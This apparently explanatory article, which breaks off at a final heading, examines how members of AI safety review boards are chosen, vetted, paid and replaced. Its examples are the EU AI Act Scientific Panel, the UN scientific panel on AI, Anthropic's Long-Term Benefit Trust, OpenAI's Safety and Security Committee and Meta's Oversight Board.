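# Appointing and keeping members of independent AI safety review boards

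## What AI safety review boards are and how they are built

An AI safety review board is a standing panel, trust or committee that advises on, checks or can stop the development of advanced AI. Its members do not run that development themselves. Governments, the United Nations and AI companies have all created such boards, and most of those now active date from 2023 or later. Their powers vary widely. Some write reports that no developer has to act on, while one elects most of the directors of Anthropic, a leading AI company.

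AI developers release successive models over several years, and the same board usually has to oversee them all, so managing its membership is a continuing job. Somebody has to choose the members, check their ties to the industry, pay them and replace them when they leave, without giving the developers control of the board.

### Four kinds of board

A government or an international organisation can recruit an expert panel to advise officials. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, provides for a Scientific Panel, which now has 60 experts. The European Commission, which recruited them, says their tasks include alerting its AI Office (the unit that supervises general-purpose models) to systemic risks and advising on how to evaluate models. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents of loss of control of models and on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems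 to build better AI systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader brief. The General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint its 40 members. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, they publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. On these descriptions, neither panel can halt a model. The European panel can at most warn the AI Office, which has powers of its own.

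A company's board of directors can assign a subject such as AI safety to a committee of its own members. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) it has two members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Safety and Security Committee, in September 2024. It named four directors to the committee, with the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, and said that they could, together with the full board, delay a model's release. Directors have formal authority that outside advisers lack, but they also owe duties to the company they are checking, so "independent" here means only independent of management.

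A trust that elects directors influences decisions about models only indirectly, because the trustees choose directors, the directors oversee the managers, and the managers make the decisions. The main example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds Class T stock. This stock has no economic value but carries the right to elect some of the company's directors. In 2023, the trust could elect one of five directors, rising in steps to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026, it could elect four of seven, although one of those four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by loops on the forum LessWrong. Narasimhan and Liddell, the two members of the safety and risk committee, both hold seats that the trust fills.

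Sources disagree about how much power this gives the trustees. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says they can stop company decisions as well as name directors. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the trust has general authority to elect and remove the Class T directors but no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate share for the co-founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on those other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Choosing directors still gives the trust real power over the company, but that power takes effect slowly and through the directors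 it elects.

The outside council is the loosest arrangement. A company invites outsiders to advise its managers, who remain free to ignore the advice. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and the ethics board of Axon, a maker of police equipment, were both outside councils, and neither lasted.

Meta's Oversight Board rules on individual decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It does not review the safety of AI models, so it fits none of these descriptions well, but it is a useful comparison because its membership rules are public and detailed. According to Schuett, Reuel and Carlier's *How to design an AI ethics board*, Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, the trustees appoint the board's members, and a contract obliges Meta to follow the board's rulings.

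The table sets out the main bodies as of December 2026. Where a figure comes from an earlier date, the cell gives it.

| Body | Seats | Who appoints | Term | Advises, decides or elects others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act Scientific Panel | 60 | European Commission | 24 months, renewable | Advises | European Commission |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 | UN General Assembly | Three years, to 11 February 2029 | Advises | Minkara |
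| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5, one of them vacant in October 2026 | The sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | One year | Elects a majority of directors; also advises | loops; Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 4 (September 2024) | OpenAI's board of directors | None announced | Decides, with the full board, whether to delay a release | OpenAI's announcement of September 2024 |
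| Meta's Oversight Board (comparison) | 22 (2023) | Trustees, after a committee of the board proposes names | Three years, renewable twice | Decides content cases | Schuett and colleagues |

### The life of one seat

Each seat on a review board needs an appointing authority, the person or body with the legal power to fill it. For the EU panel, that is the Commission. Anthropic's trust, which the company designed with five seats, is a self-perpetuating board, meaning that the trustees already in office choose their successors. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, took one of the seats, Anthropic stated that the trustees do this "in consultation with" the company. Outsiders cannot tell how much the consultation affects the trustees' choices, because, as loops points out, the agreement that governs the trust is not public.

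Before joining a board, candidates should be screened for conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal ties that could sway their judgement or reasonably appear to. Anthropic's trustees, for example, are not allowed to hold a financial stake in the company. Members then serve a fixed term, which is one year for Anthropic's trustees. When a term ends, the appointing authority can renew it or choose someone else. Under a holdover rule, the old member can stay until the successor arrives.

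A board's quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a matter because of a conflict of interest. It differs from ordinary abstention, where a member declines to vote out of doubt or mild disagreement. On a small board, a single recusal can prevent a decision. Suppose two seats on a five-seat trust are empty and the quorum is three. If one of the remaining members must withdraw from a matter, and the rules do not count that member towards the quorum, the other two cannot decide it.

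A seat falls vacant when a member's term expires or when the member resigns, dies or is removed. Removal can be at will, for any reason or none, or only for cause, on stated grounds such as misconduct. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar resigned from the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Some older institutions impose a cooling-off period, during which a former member may not work for the organisation they oversaw. Kahn's account shows no gap between Cuéllar's two posts, so it seems none applied. Nor could a holdover rule have kept him in the seat until a successor was appointed, since he had joined the management that the trust exists to check.

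Cuéllar's seat stayed empty for at least seven weeks after he left. On 21 October 2026 Anthropic announced that the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs had joined the trust, filling one of two open seats. Until then, its only members were Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke. To avoid a new search after each departure, some appointing authorities keep a reserve list of candidates they have already judged suitable.

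### Why a long programme strains membership

Most people qualified to sit on these boards already have a job. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Fontaine runs a think tank in Washington, and Stubbs is a Harvard professor. Most members of the EU panel work in universities. Part-time service is manageable when a board has one question to settle, but much harder when new questions arise regularly. thezvi's review of Anthropic's recent record mentions four versions of its Opus model, from 4.7 to 5.5, all released in 2026. A trustee who serves a single one-year term may see several models released and replaced while working full time elsewhere.

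Ties to developers narrow the pool of candidates further. The people who know advanced models best often work for the companies that build them, have worked for them, or hope to. A strict rule against such ties protects independence but would rule out many of them. Anthropic describes its trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four whom Kahn names are a health executive, a foreign-policy specialist, an economist and an astrophysicist, and he presents none of them as an AI safety researcher. thezvi complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That is one commentator's judgement, and a trust that mainly chooses directors may need judges of character more than machine-learning specialists. The same membership would be harder to defend on a board that had to assess the models itself.

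Cuéllar's move illustrates the opposite pull, from the board to the company. Serving on a board gives a member knowledge and contacts that the company values, and the company can usually offer more money and influence than the board can. A board may lose nobody this way in one year, but over ten years such departures become regular.

A board that approved an earlier model on certain conditions also needs someone who remembers why it set them and what the company promised in return. Minutes record the decision but less of the argument behind it. All 40 terms on the UN panel end on the same day in February 2029, so unless the General Assembly reappoints a good number of the members, the second panel will start with little first-hand knowledge of the first one's work. The standard remedy is to stagger terms so that only part of a board changes at once. Anthropic plans something similar for its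 directors, though only in the distant future. The Standard reported that once most of the co-founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms.

### An early statement of the design choices

In April 2023, Schuett and Carlier of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Reuel of Stanford published a paper on how an AI company should build an ethics board that reduces risk. The paper, which came out some months before Anthropic publicly described its trust, divides the question into five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions, and its resources.

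On membership, they put most weight on the initial appointments, because a bad start can end a board. They cite Google's council, where two disputed appointments set off petitions inside the company and contributed to the council's closure a week after it was announced. They therefore favour a formation committee with the time and expertise to choose the first members. After that, they argue, a board is more independent if it fills its own seats, since a company that kept control of appointments could change the board's direction over the years. This argument is sound on capture by the company, but it leaves open what happens when a self-perpetuating board chooses badly and nobody outside it can correct the mistake.

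They think removing a member should require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and should never be based on the substance of the member's decisions. They ask companies to consider expertise (technical, ethical and legal), diversity, seniority and public reputation when choosing members. Directors and management are more likely to listen to senior people, which matters most on boards that can only advise. But senior people are also harder to recruit and often leave the actual work to junior staff.

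Schuett and colleagues found that most boards had between 10 and 20 members. Their examples ranged from 8 on Google's council to 22 on Meta's Oversight Board, with 20 on an internal Microsoft committee and 11 on Axon's ethics board. The newer bodies fall outside that range, with 60 and 40 members on the two public panels and five on Anthropic's trust. Larger boards can handle more cases and include a wider mix of people, but they have more trouble reaching agreement and filling their seats. One member's conflict of interest matters more on a small board.

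None of the outside boards the three authors looked at seemed to need full-time members. Axon's board held two official meetings a year and paid each member $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting attended, or $15,000 for attending both, before travel expenses. Members of Meta's Oversight Board work part-time and reportedly receive six-figure salaries. The authors note that full-time members would get to know a company's practices far better but would be expensive and hard to find.

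All of this is based on a handful of boards and on reasoning about incentives. The paper doesn't compare outcomes under different rules, and in 2023 there was hardly anything to compare. Its remarks on voting still hold up well. A majority can mean a majority of all members or only of those present. On a board of ten, the first takes six votes, while the second takes four if seven people attend. The paper suggests that a natural quorum is the number of members who could form a majority. It warns that a board that sets the voting threshold or the quorum too high may be unable to adopt some decisions and will drift towards inaction. For a safety board, the effect of inaction depends on the default. If a company may release a model unless the board objects, the lack of a quorum in practice lets the release go ahead, whereas if the company needs the board's approval first, it delays the release.

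## How governments and international bodies choose members

Public authorities usually fill review boards by an open procedure. They publish criteria and invite applications, officials assess the candidates, and a minister, commission or assembly makes the appointments. The main argument for this procedure is that public rules and open applications protect independence by making it harder for a politician or company to install friends. The EU's Scientific Panel and the UN's scientific panel on AI both filled their seats this way between June 2025 and June 2026, providing some evidence on whether the argument holds.

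### The EU panel

Under Article 68 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission selects the experts who sit on the scientific panel. It must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, on how many to appoint, but not on individual names. Each expert must have expertise in AI, be independent of the companies that provide AI systems and models, and be able to work carefully and objectively. The article also requires fair representation by gender and geography but doesn't define "fair".

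The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which took effect that March, sets detailed rules for choosing members of an expert panel. Each EU country should have between one and three experts on the panel, as should Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the wider European Economic Area. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The minimum of one expert per country does not apply if a country has no applicant who meets the criteria, or if meeting it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. The Commission also aims for gender balance as far as possible, and between two equally qualified candidates it prefers the one from the underrepresented gender.

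The national minimums take up half the seats on a panel of 60, the largest the regulation allows. For each of those 30 seats, the Commission may be comparing candidates from a single country. A fourth German cannot be appointed, even if she is better qualified than the only eligible applicant from a smaller state. People from outside the 30 countries compete for at most 12 seats. The minimums also give the panel members who know almost every national market, which is useful because national authorities can ask for its help too.

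The European Commission accepted applications for its AI scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and no job or contract with an AI provider. They also needed expertise in at least one of eight fields, including testing what models can do and measuring the computing power used to train them. Candidates submitted a statement of motivation, a CV and a declaration of interests, and could add a letter from a public authority vouching for their expertise.

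The Commission's selection criteria were expertise, independence, impartiality and the ability to work diligently. The body of the call gives no points or weights for these criteria. Applicants could see whether they were eligible but could not predict how the Commission would rank them against other eligible people, and outsiders cannot reconstruct the ranking.

Officials had also narrowed the pool of candidates before anyone applied. Under the regulation, relevant expertise includes applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. In the call for applications, officials sought people who could help enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The main criterion did not mention those three areas, although fundamental rights and discrimination came up within two of the eight fields. This priority was reasonable for a panel that mostly advises on general-purpose models, but it probably shaped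 the membership as much as any later choice between two applicants, and it attracted much less attention.

The European Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The published list has 60 members, of whom 49 are nationals of the 30 countries, one more than the four-fifths rule requires. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three members, and only Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members come from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since the Commission filled 11 of the 12 seats open to nationals of other countries, the nationality rule may well have excluded people the Commission would otherwise have chosen.

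The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the recommendation of the panel's members. A recommendation needs a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are full. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The Commission keeps a good deal of influence after appointing the panel. In consultation with the chair, it decides which members work on each task. Its AI Office and its Joint Research Centre run the panel's secretariat, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission could therefore leave an awkward expert on the panel and give her no work. The main safeguard is that members can, on their own initiative, prepare a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a model's systemic risks. A simple majority of the members can issue one without the Commission's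 permission.

### The UN panel

States negotiated the UN panel's rules over several months in 2025. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, describe a two-tier draft from March of that year. The General Assembly would have elected an advisory committee of 40 people, and the Secretary-General would have appointed a second committee of 20 experts. The paper suggests giving the 40 upper seats to governments, which would approve the list of experts by a two-thirds majority. In exchange, no expert could currently work for a government or for industry.

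By June the negotiators had moved to a single panel. Under a draft from the United Nations (2025), the Secretary-General would recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), dropped the word "closed" and required him to publish the criteria for the call. He still had to recommend exactly as many names as there were seats. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and nobody who works for the UN system may serve.

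Developing countries wanted more involvement in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries' bloc before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, so his account is first-hand but comes from one side. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. Both sides can claim partial success because this wording does not settle how much a government's backing should count.

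The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, asked for an application form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. It covered a wider range of subjects than the EU's call. Specialists in machine learning could apply, as could people who worked on AI in medicine or engineering, or on its ethics, law and economics. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for every seat.

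*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* describes the assessment as an independent review by three bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three belong to the UN system, and the last is part of the Secretary-General's administration. *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* says that the same three would supply staff for the panel's secretariat, coordinated by Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill. The reviewers may have been independent of governments and companies, but they were not outsiders to the institution making the recommendation.

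Guterres published his list of 19 women and 21 men on 4 February 2026. Gill told journalists that expertise came first and that geography and gender balance also played a part (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*). IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists members from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and one from each of the others, including Saint Kitts and Nevis. That distribution makes sense for a panel that has to persuade every government to trust its reports, but it would make little sense for a board that had to analyze a new model in two weeks.

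The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had insisted on a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected mainly to having such a panel at all. She called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and invoked national sovereignty, although two of the 40 nominees were American.

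Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained because of one expert, nominated by Russia, who he said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. He called this a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against one and approve the other 39. A name-by-name vote would have let Ukraine oppose that expert alone, but it would also have let any large bloc strike out scientists whose findings it expected to dislike. On balance, the single vote probably protected the members. It also meant that Guterres had in effect chosen them, since the Assembly could only accept or reject the whole list.

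Once in office, the UN members had more freedom than their EU counterparts. On 3 March they elected their co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Under the resolution, one co-chair had to come from a developed country and the other from a developing one, and the members had to consider geographical and gender balance when filling the panel's leading posts.

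### Appointments in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most committees that a federal agency sets up to get advice from outside government. The agency first writes a charter, which states the committee's purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The committee cannot meet until the agency has filed the charter with Congress, and the charter normally lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. The membership must be fairly balanced in its points of view, and the agency must guard against improper influence on the committee's advice, including influence from the agency itself. The agency announces meetings in advance in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and most meetings are open to the public.

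Most of this openness concerns the committee's work. The Act does not require an agency to advertise seats or have anyone independent assess the candidates, although many agencies invite nominations. Unless another law provides otherwise, the head of the agency picks the members. Balance is a different aim from independence. An agency could balance an AI safety committee by seating developers' employees next to their critics, whereas the EU's rules would exclude the employees. The balance requirement is also hard to enforce, because American judges have disagreed about whether a court can rule on a committee's balance.

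British ministers fill many public posts under the Governance Code on Public Appointments, which the government first issued in December 2016. Under that edition, the department advertises the post and sets up an advisory assessment panel, which must include at least one member from outside the department. The panel interviews candidates against the published criteria and tells the minister which are fit to appoint, and the minister chooses among them.

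Ministers also agree the job description before the competition opens, and they can suggest candidates to the assessment panel. They can appoint someone the panel judged unfit or, in exceptional cases, appoint someone without a competition. To do either, they must consult the Commissioner for Public Appointments, an independent regulator, and justify the decision in public. The Commissioner can criticise an appointment but cannot block it. The code covers only bodies on an official list, so it would not automatically cover a new AI review board.

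British ministers can overrule everyone else involved, but someone other than the appointing authority's own staff helps judge the candidates, and a minister who ignores the result has to say so. Both AI panels lack these safeguards. The Commission assessed and appointed its candidates itself. For the UN panel, officials from the UN system assessed the candidates and the UN Secretary-General drew up the list. No rule would have required disclosure if either had passed over a stronger candidate for political reasons.

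### How far openness protects independence

Both AI panels recruited through open calls, but they differed in their independence from the industry. By Oweke's count, four of the UN's 40 experts have their main job at a large American technology company. The EU's rules would have barred anyone working for an AI provider, while the UN resolution asks candidates only to disclose their interests. The difference therefore came from the rules on who could apply, and the open call by itself did little to secure independence. Morse and colleagues proposed an exclusion that would also have kept the four, and probably the Russian banker, off their expert committee. They would instead have drawn on industry's knowledge through a separate advisory council and by letting up to three people with industry ties join each working group.

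Independence from governments is harder to judge. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists government among the backgrounds of the 40 members, and nothing in the resolution bars serving officials. All 40 serve in a personal capacity, meaning that they speak for themselves and take no instructions, but a civil servant on the panel would still work for their government. The EU panel has a different problem, because it advises the AI Office, which is part of the institution that appointed the members and decides whether to renew them. An expert who thought the AI Office was ignoring good warnings would have some reason to soften the criticism.

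A large response to an open call raises the standard of the candidates, but it also gives the appointing authority more freedom to shape the panel. If three qualified people apply for two seats, the authority has little choice. With 65 applicants per seat, it could probably assemble a well-qualified panel with almost any outlook on catastrophic risks or regulation, and every member would meet the published criteria. There is no evidence that Guterres or the Commission did this, but an open call would not have prevented it, and the published record would look much the same if they had.

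In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel's first report gave most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less to the harms of systems already in use. They noted that this matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The emphasis may be right, and they say they do not doubt those members' integrity. They object that the panel did not explain how it chose its priorities, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgement or is a side effect of who was selected. Virginia Dignum sat on the earlier UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the project.

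The open procedure does offer real protection against crude patronage. Anyone can confirm from the EU list that the Commission kept to its nationality quotas, and the Commission has to publish each member's CV and declaration of interests. The UN had published no declarations for its individual members when Tucker and colleagues wrote in July 2026. Published criteria also make it embarrassing to appoint somebody plainly unqualified. These measures do much less to stop an authority from choosing among qualified candidates by their opinions, which is the more likely threat to a body of experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

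The UN and EU panels both used open calls, but Bengio co-chairs the first and is also a member of the second. One shared member isn't a serious problem, and both panels are clearly stronger for having him. But some of the best-known experts will probably be chosen under almost any procedure, and two boards that share members are less of a check on each other than they appear.

### What the procedure costs in time

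The dates in the table come from the two institutions' own documents. The last row shows the time from the opening of the call to the appointments as a fraction of one full term.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the detailed rules | 7 March 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Opening of the call | 16 June 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| Close of the call | 14 September 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
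| Appointment of members | 1 June 2026 | 12 February 2026 |
| Call to appointment | 350 days | 140 days |
| Length of term | 24 months | 3 years |
| Selection time as a share of one term | 48% | 13% |

The Commission took 350 days to choose the panel, nearly half as long as the panel will serve. If the next selection takes as long, the Commission will have to open the call in mid-June 2027, little more than a year after the first members started, to have new members in place by 1 June 2028. Renewing most of the first members would avoid much of this work, but the second panel's membership would then depend less on open competition and more on the Commission's opinion of how each member had behaved.

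The delay also left the AI Office without a scientific panel to advise or warn it for the first ten months after Article 68 began to apply on 2 August 2025. Some of this gap was avoidable. After adopting the detailed rules in March 2025, the Commission waited 101 days to invite applications, kept the call open for 90 days, and took another 260 days to announce the result.

After applications closed, the UN took 104 days to choose members from more than 2,600 applicants. The Assembly's part, a political vote, took only eight of those days. The Commission took longer. It had to meet 30 national minimums and apply strict rules on ties to industry, which may explain part of the difference but seems unlikely to explain all of it. Britain's code sets departments a target of three months from the closing date, though they have often missed it.

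The UN's short call for applications, open for 36 days and only in English, favoured people who already followed UN business or had a government to alert them. The EU kept its call open two and a half times as long and accepted applications in any of its official languages. The UN also had a fixed deadline, because the panel had to present its first report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. That gave members 144 days from their appointment, about as long as the UN had spent choosing them. In that time they also had to settle their own working methods, since, as Oweke points out, the resolution had left them to write the rules, and the report they published was preliminary.

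A board that oversees successive models cannot do its job well if it often has gaps as long as the EU's. The Commission's 2025 call listed recursive self-improvement and loss of control among the risks on which it wanted expertise, so its officials had anticipated the questions. The panel held its special meeting on those two subjects in October 2026, almost sixteen months after the call opened.

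## How companies choose members, and how this differs from public appointment

A company can fill a review board without a law, a public call or a vote by governments. Its directors decide what sort of people they want, approach them privately and announce the result. The obvious objection is that a developer should not pick the people who check it. Companies have written rules to address this, though none of their arrangements removes the company from the choice entirely. Anthropic and Meta helped choose the first members, then handed the choice of successors to others. OpenAI put its safety committee inside the non-profit that controls the business and made commitments about it to two state attorneys general.

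### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic planned its trust well before choosing its members. The documents for a 2021 investment round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the time in between to test the legal design and look for members. The company's board ran the search, which took a year and included interviews. The board wanted thoughtful people of strong character who understood AI's risks, benefits and likely course.

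The board chose five people:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under human control
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

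Criteria as broad as these rule out almost nobody, so an outsider cannot use them to judge the choices. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted that at least two of the five had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and that Anthropic's leaders were close to it too. Many of the people who worried early about advanced AI belonged to that movement, so these ties don't show that the board picked its friends. But a private search mostly reaches people the searchers already know or have heard of, and an open call would have let others apply.

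Since then, the trustees have elected new trustees by a vote among themselves. The lawyers who drafted the trust write in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. They compare the trustees' elections to a hospital whose directors choose their own successors, and they present the consultation as a way of keeping the trustees accountable. The trustees can appoint someone despite an objection, but in practice five part-time trustees who depend on the company for information would need a strong reason to appoint somebody the chief executive had opposed. If they dropped a candidate at that stage, nobody outside would hear of it.

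By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five members, all chosen directly by the company, who was still serving. The company's indirect influence may last longer, because the people it chose went on to choose others and consulted it each time. Anthropic's (2026) announcement on 9 July that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke included praise from Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Kahn quotes her praising Christopher Stubbs similarly in October. This is ordinary courtesy, but it also suggests that both men were acceptable to the managers they would be checking.

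For three years, outsiders could not check most of these rules. A post titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. Anthropic made the rules public in late October 2026, when it filed the trust agreement along with the prospectus for its share sale. Outsiders still cannot see the trustees' reasons for preferring one candidate to another.

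### From trustees to directors and committees

Under the prospectus, the trustees elect four of the seven directors, and the co-founders decide the other three seats through a special share. A majority of the seven co-founders controls how that share is voted, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so any four who agree can fill all three seats.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that filling one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority. This may never matter while the trustees and the founders get along, but in a serious dispute, whoever can withhold that approval could decide which side controls the board.

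The board then divides its work among committees. The trust elected both members of the safety and risk committee, which gives that committee some independence from the founders. The committee would lose part of that independence if the board later added a founder to it.

Anthropic's nominating and corporate governance committee is less independent than its audit and compensation committees, which Financial Express reports consist entirely of independent directors. On most boards, a nominating committee recommends director candidates and often proposes members for the other committees. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors. The Standard reported that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the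 board and is using the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei on the committee.

Oddly, the trust exists to keep the board independent of commercial pressure, yet its voting power allows an executive to help with nominations. The practical damage is probably limited, because the trustees elect the majority of directors, not the nominating committee. But if that committee proposes who joins the safety and risk committee, as is common elsewhere, a senior manager will help choose the directors who oversee the safety of her own company's models.

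The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus and a company spokesperson who spoke to TheWrap in 2023. They do vote on some risk reports. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But the board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the risks other developers already create, Sharma notes. Judging that argument takes some technical knowledge, which makes the shortage of AI specialists among the trustees harder to excuse.

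### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's current rules follow a failed attempt at oversight. In November 2023 the directors of its non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety.

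Those directors did not answer to shareholders and had clear legal authority to act, but they could not keep their seats once employees and investors opposed them. Rules about appointing members matter less if the people a board oversees can force those members out.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns 26% of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained commitments before letting it proceed. Under the memorandum with California, the foundation keeps the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors, and the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the foundation. The committee can order changes to safety procedures and can stop the release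 of a model even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. These powers go further than the shared power to delay releases that OpenAI announced in 2024.

The foundation's board chooses the committee's members from among its own directors, so an outsider must be elected to the board before joining the committee. Because the foundation has no shareholders, the sitting directors also elect new directors, which makes the board self-perpetuating. The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its commitments but do not appoint anyone. In September 2026 the foundation added Christiano, formerly one of Anthropic's trustees, to its board.

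This arrangement is weakest where the foundation and the company overlap. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Altman was a director of both when the restructuring took effect, so he had a vote on who joined the body his overseers are drawn from. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But she said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not have this conflict because he sits only on the foundation's board.

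OpenAI's committee can stop a model's release directly, but its members come from a board that shares many of its directors with the company. Anthropic's trustees sit outside the company's board and management, but for most decisions they can only choose directors and rely on them to act. A developer could combine the strengths of both arrangements by letting an outside trust appoint a committee with power over releases, though neither company has done so.

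### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook (now Meta) published a charter for its Oversight Board in September 2019. Under the charter, the company chose a few co-chairs, the co-chairs and the company together chose candidates for the remaining seats, and the trustees of the board's trust formally appointed them. The first 20 members, including four co-chairs, took office in May 2020.

For later appointments, a committee of sitting members reviews candidates and proposes names, and the trustees appoint them. Anyone, including Meta, can suggest a candidate.

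The law professor Noah Feldman first proposed the Oversight Board to Facebook and later helped Anthropic design its trust. In both bodies, the company has a large say in the first members, who then choose most of the later members. But Meta gave up sole control earlier. After naming the co-chairs, it needed their agreement on everyone else, whereas Anthropic's board chose all five original trustees by itself.

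Meta's procedure also requires a second approval, from the trustees, who could refuse to appoint an unsuitable friend proposed by the sitting members. How well this check works depends on the trustees, though, and Meta appoints them. Anthropic's trustees need no such approval from anyone outside the trust, although they must hear the company's views.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it cannot remove a company's power to make appointments. Under ordinary company law, directors decide which of them sit on a committee, and a company hires its own auditors unless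 a statute requires otherwise.

A statute could add safeguards like those in financial auditing. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of independent directors to appoint a listed company's auditor, and a public regulator inspects the audit firms. Under a similar law for AI, the company would still choose its auditor, but the managers under review would not make the choice, and someone outside the company would have the power to check the auditor's work.

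### The two kinds of appointment compared

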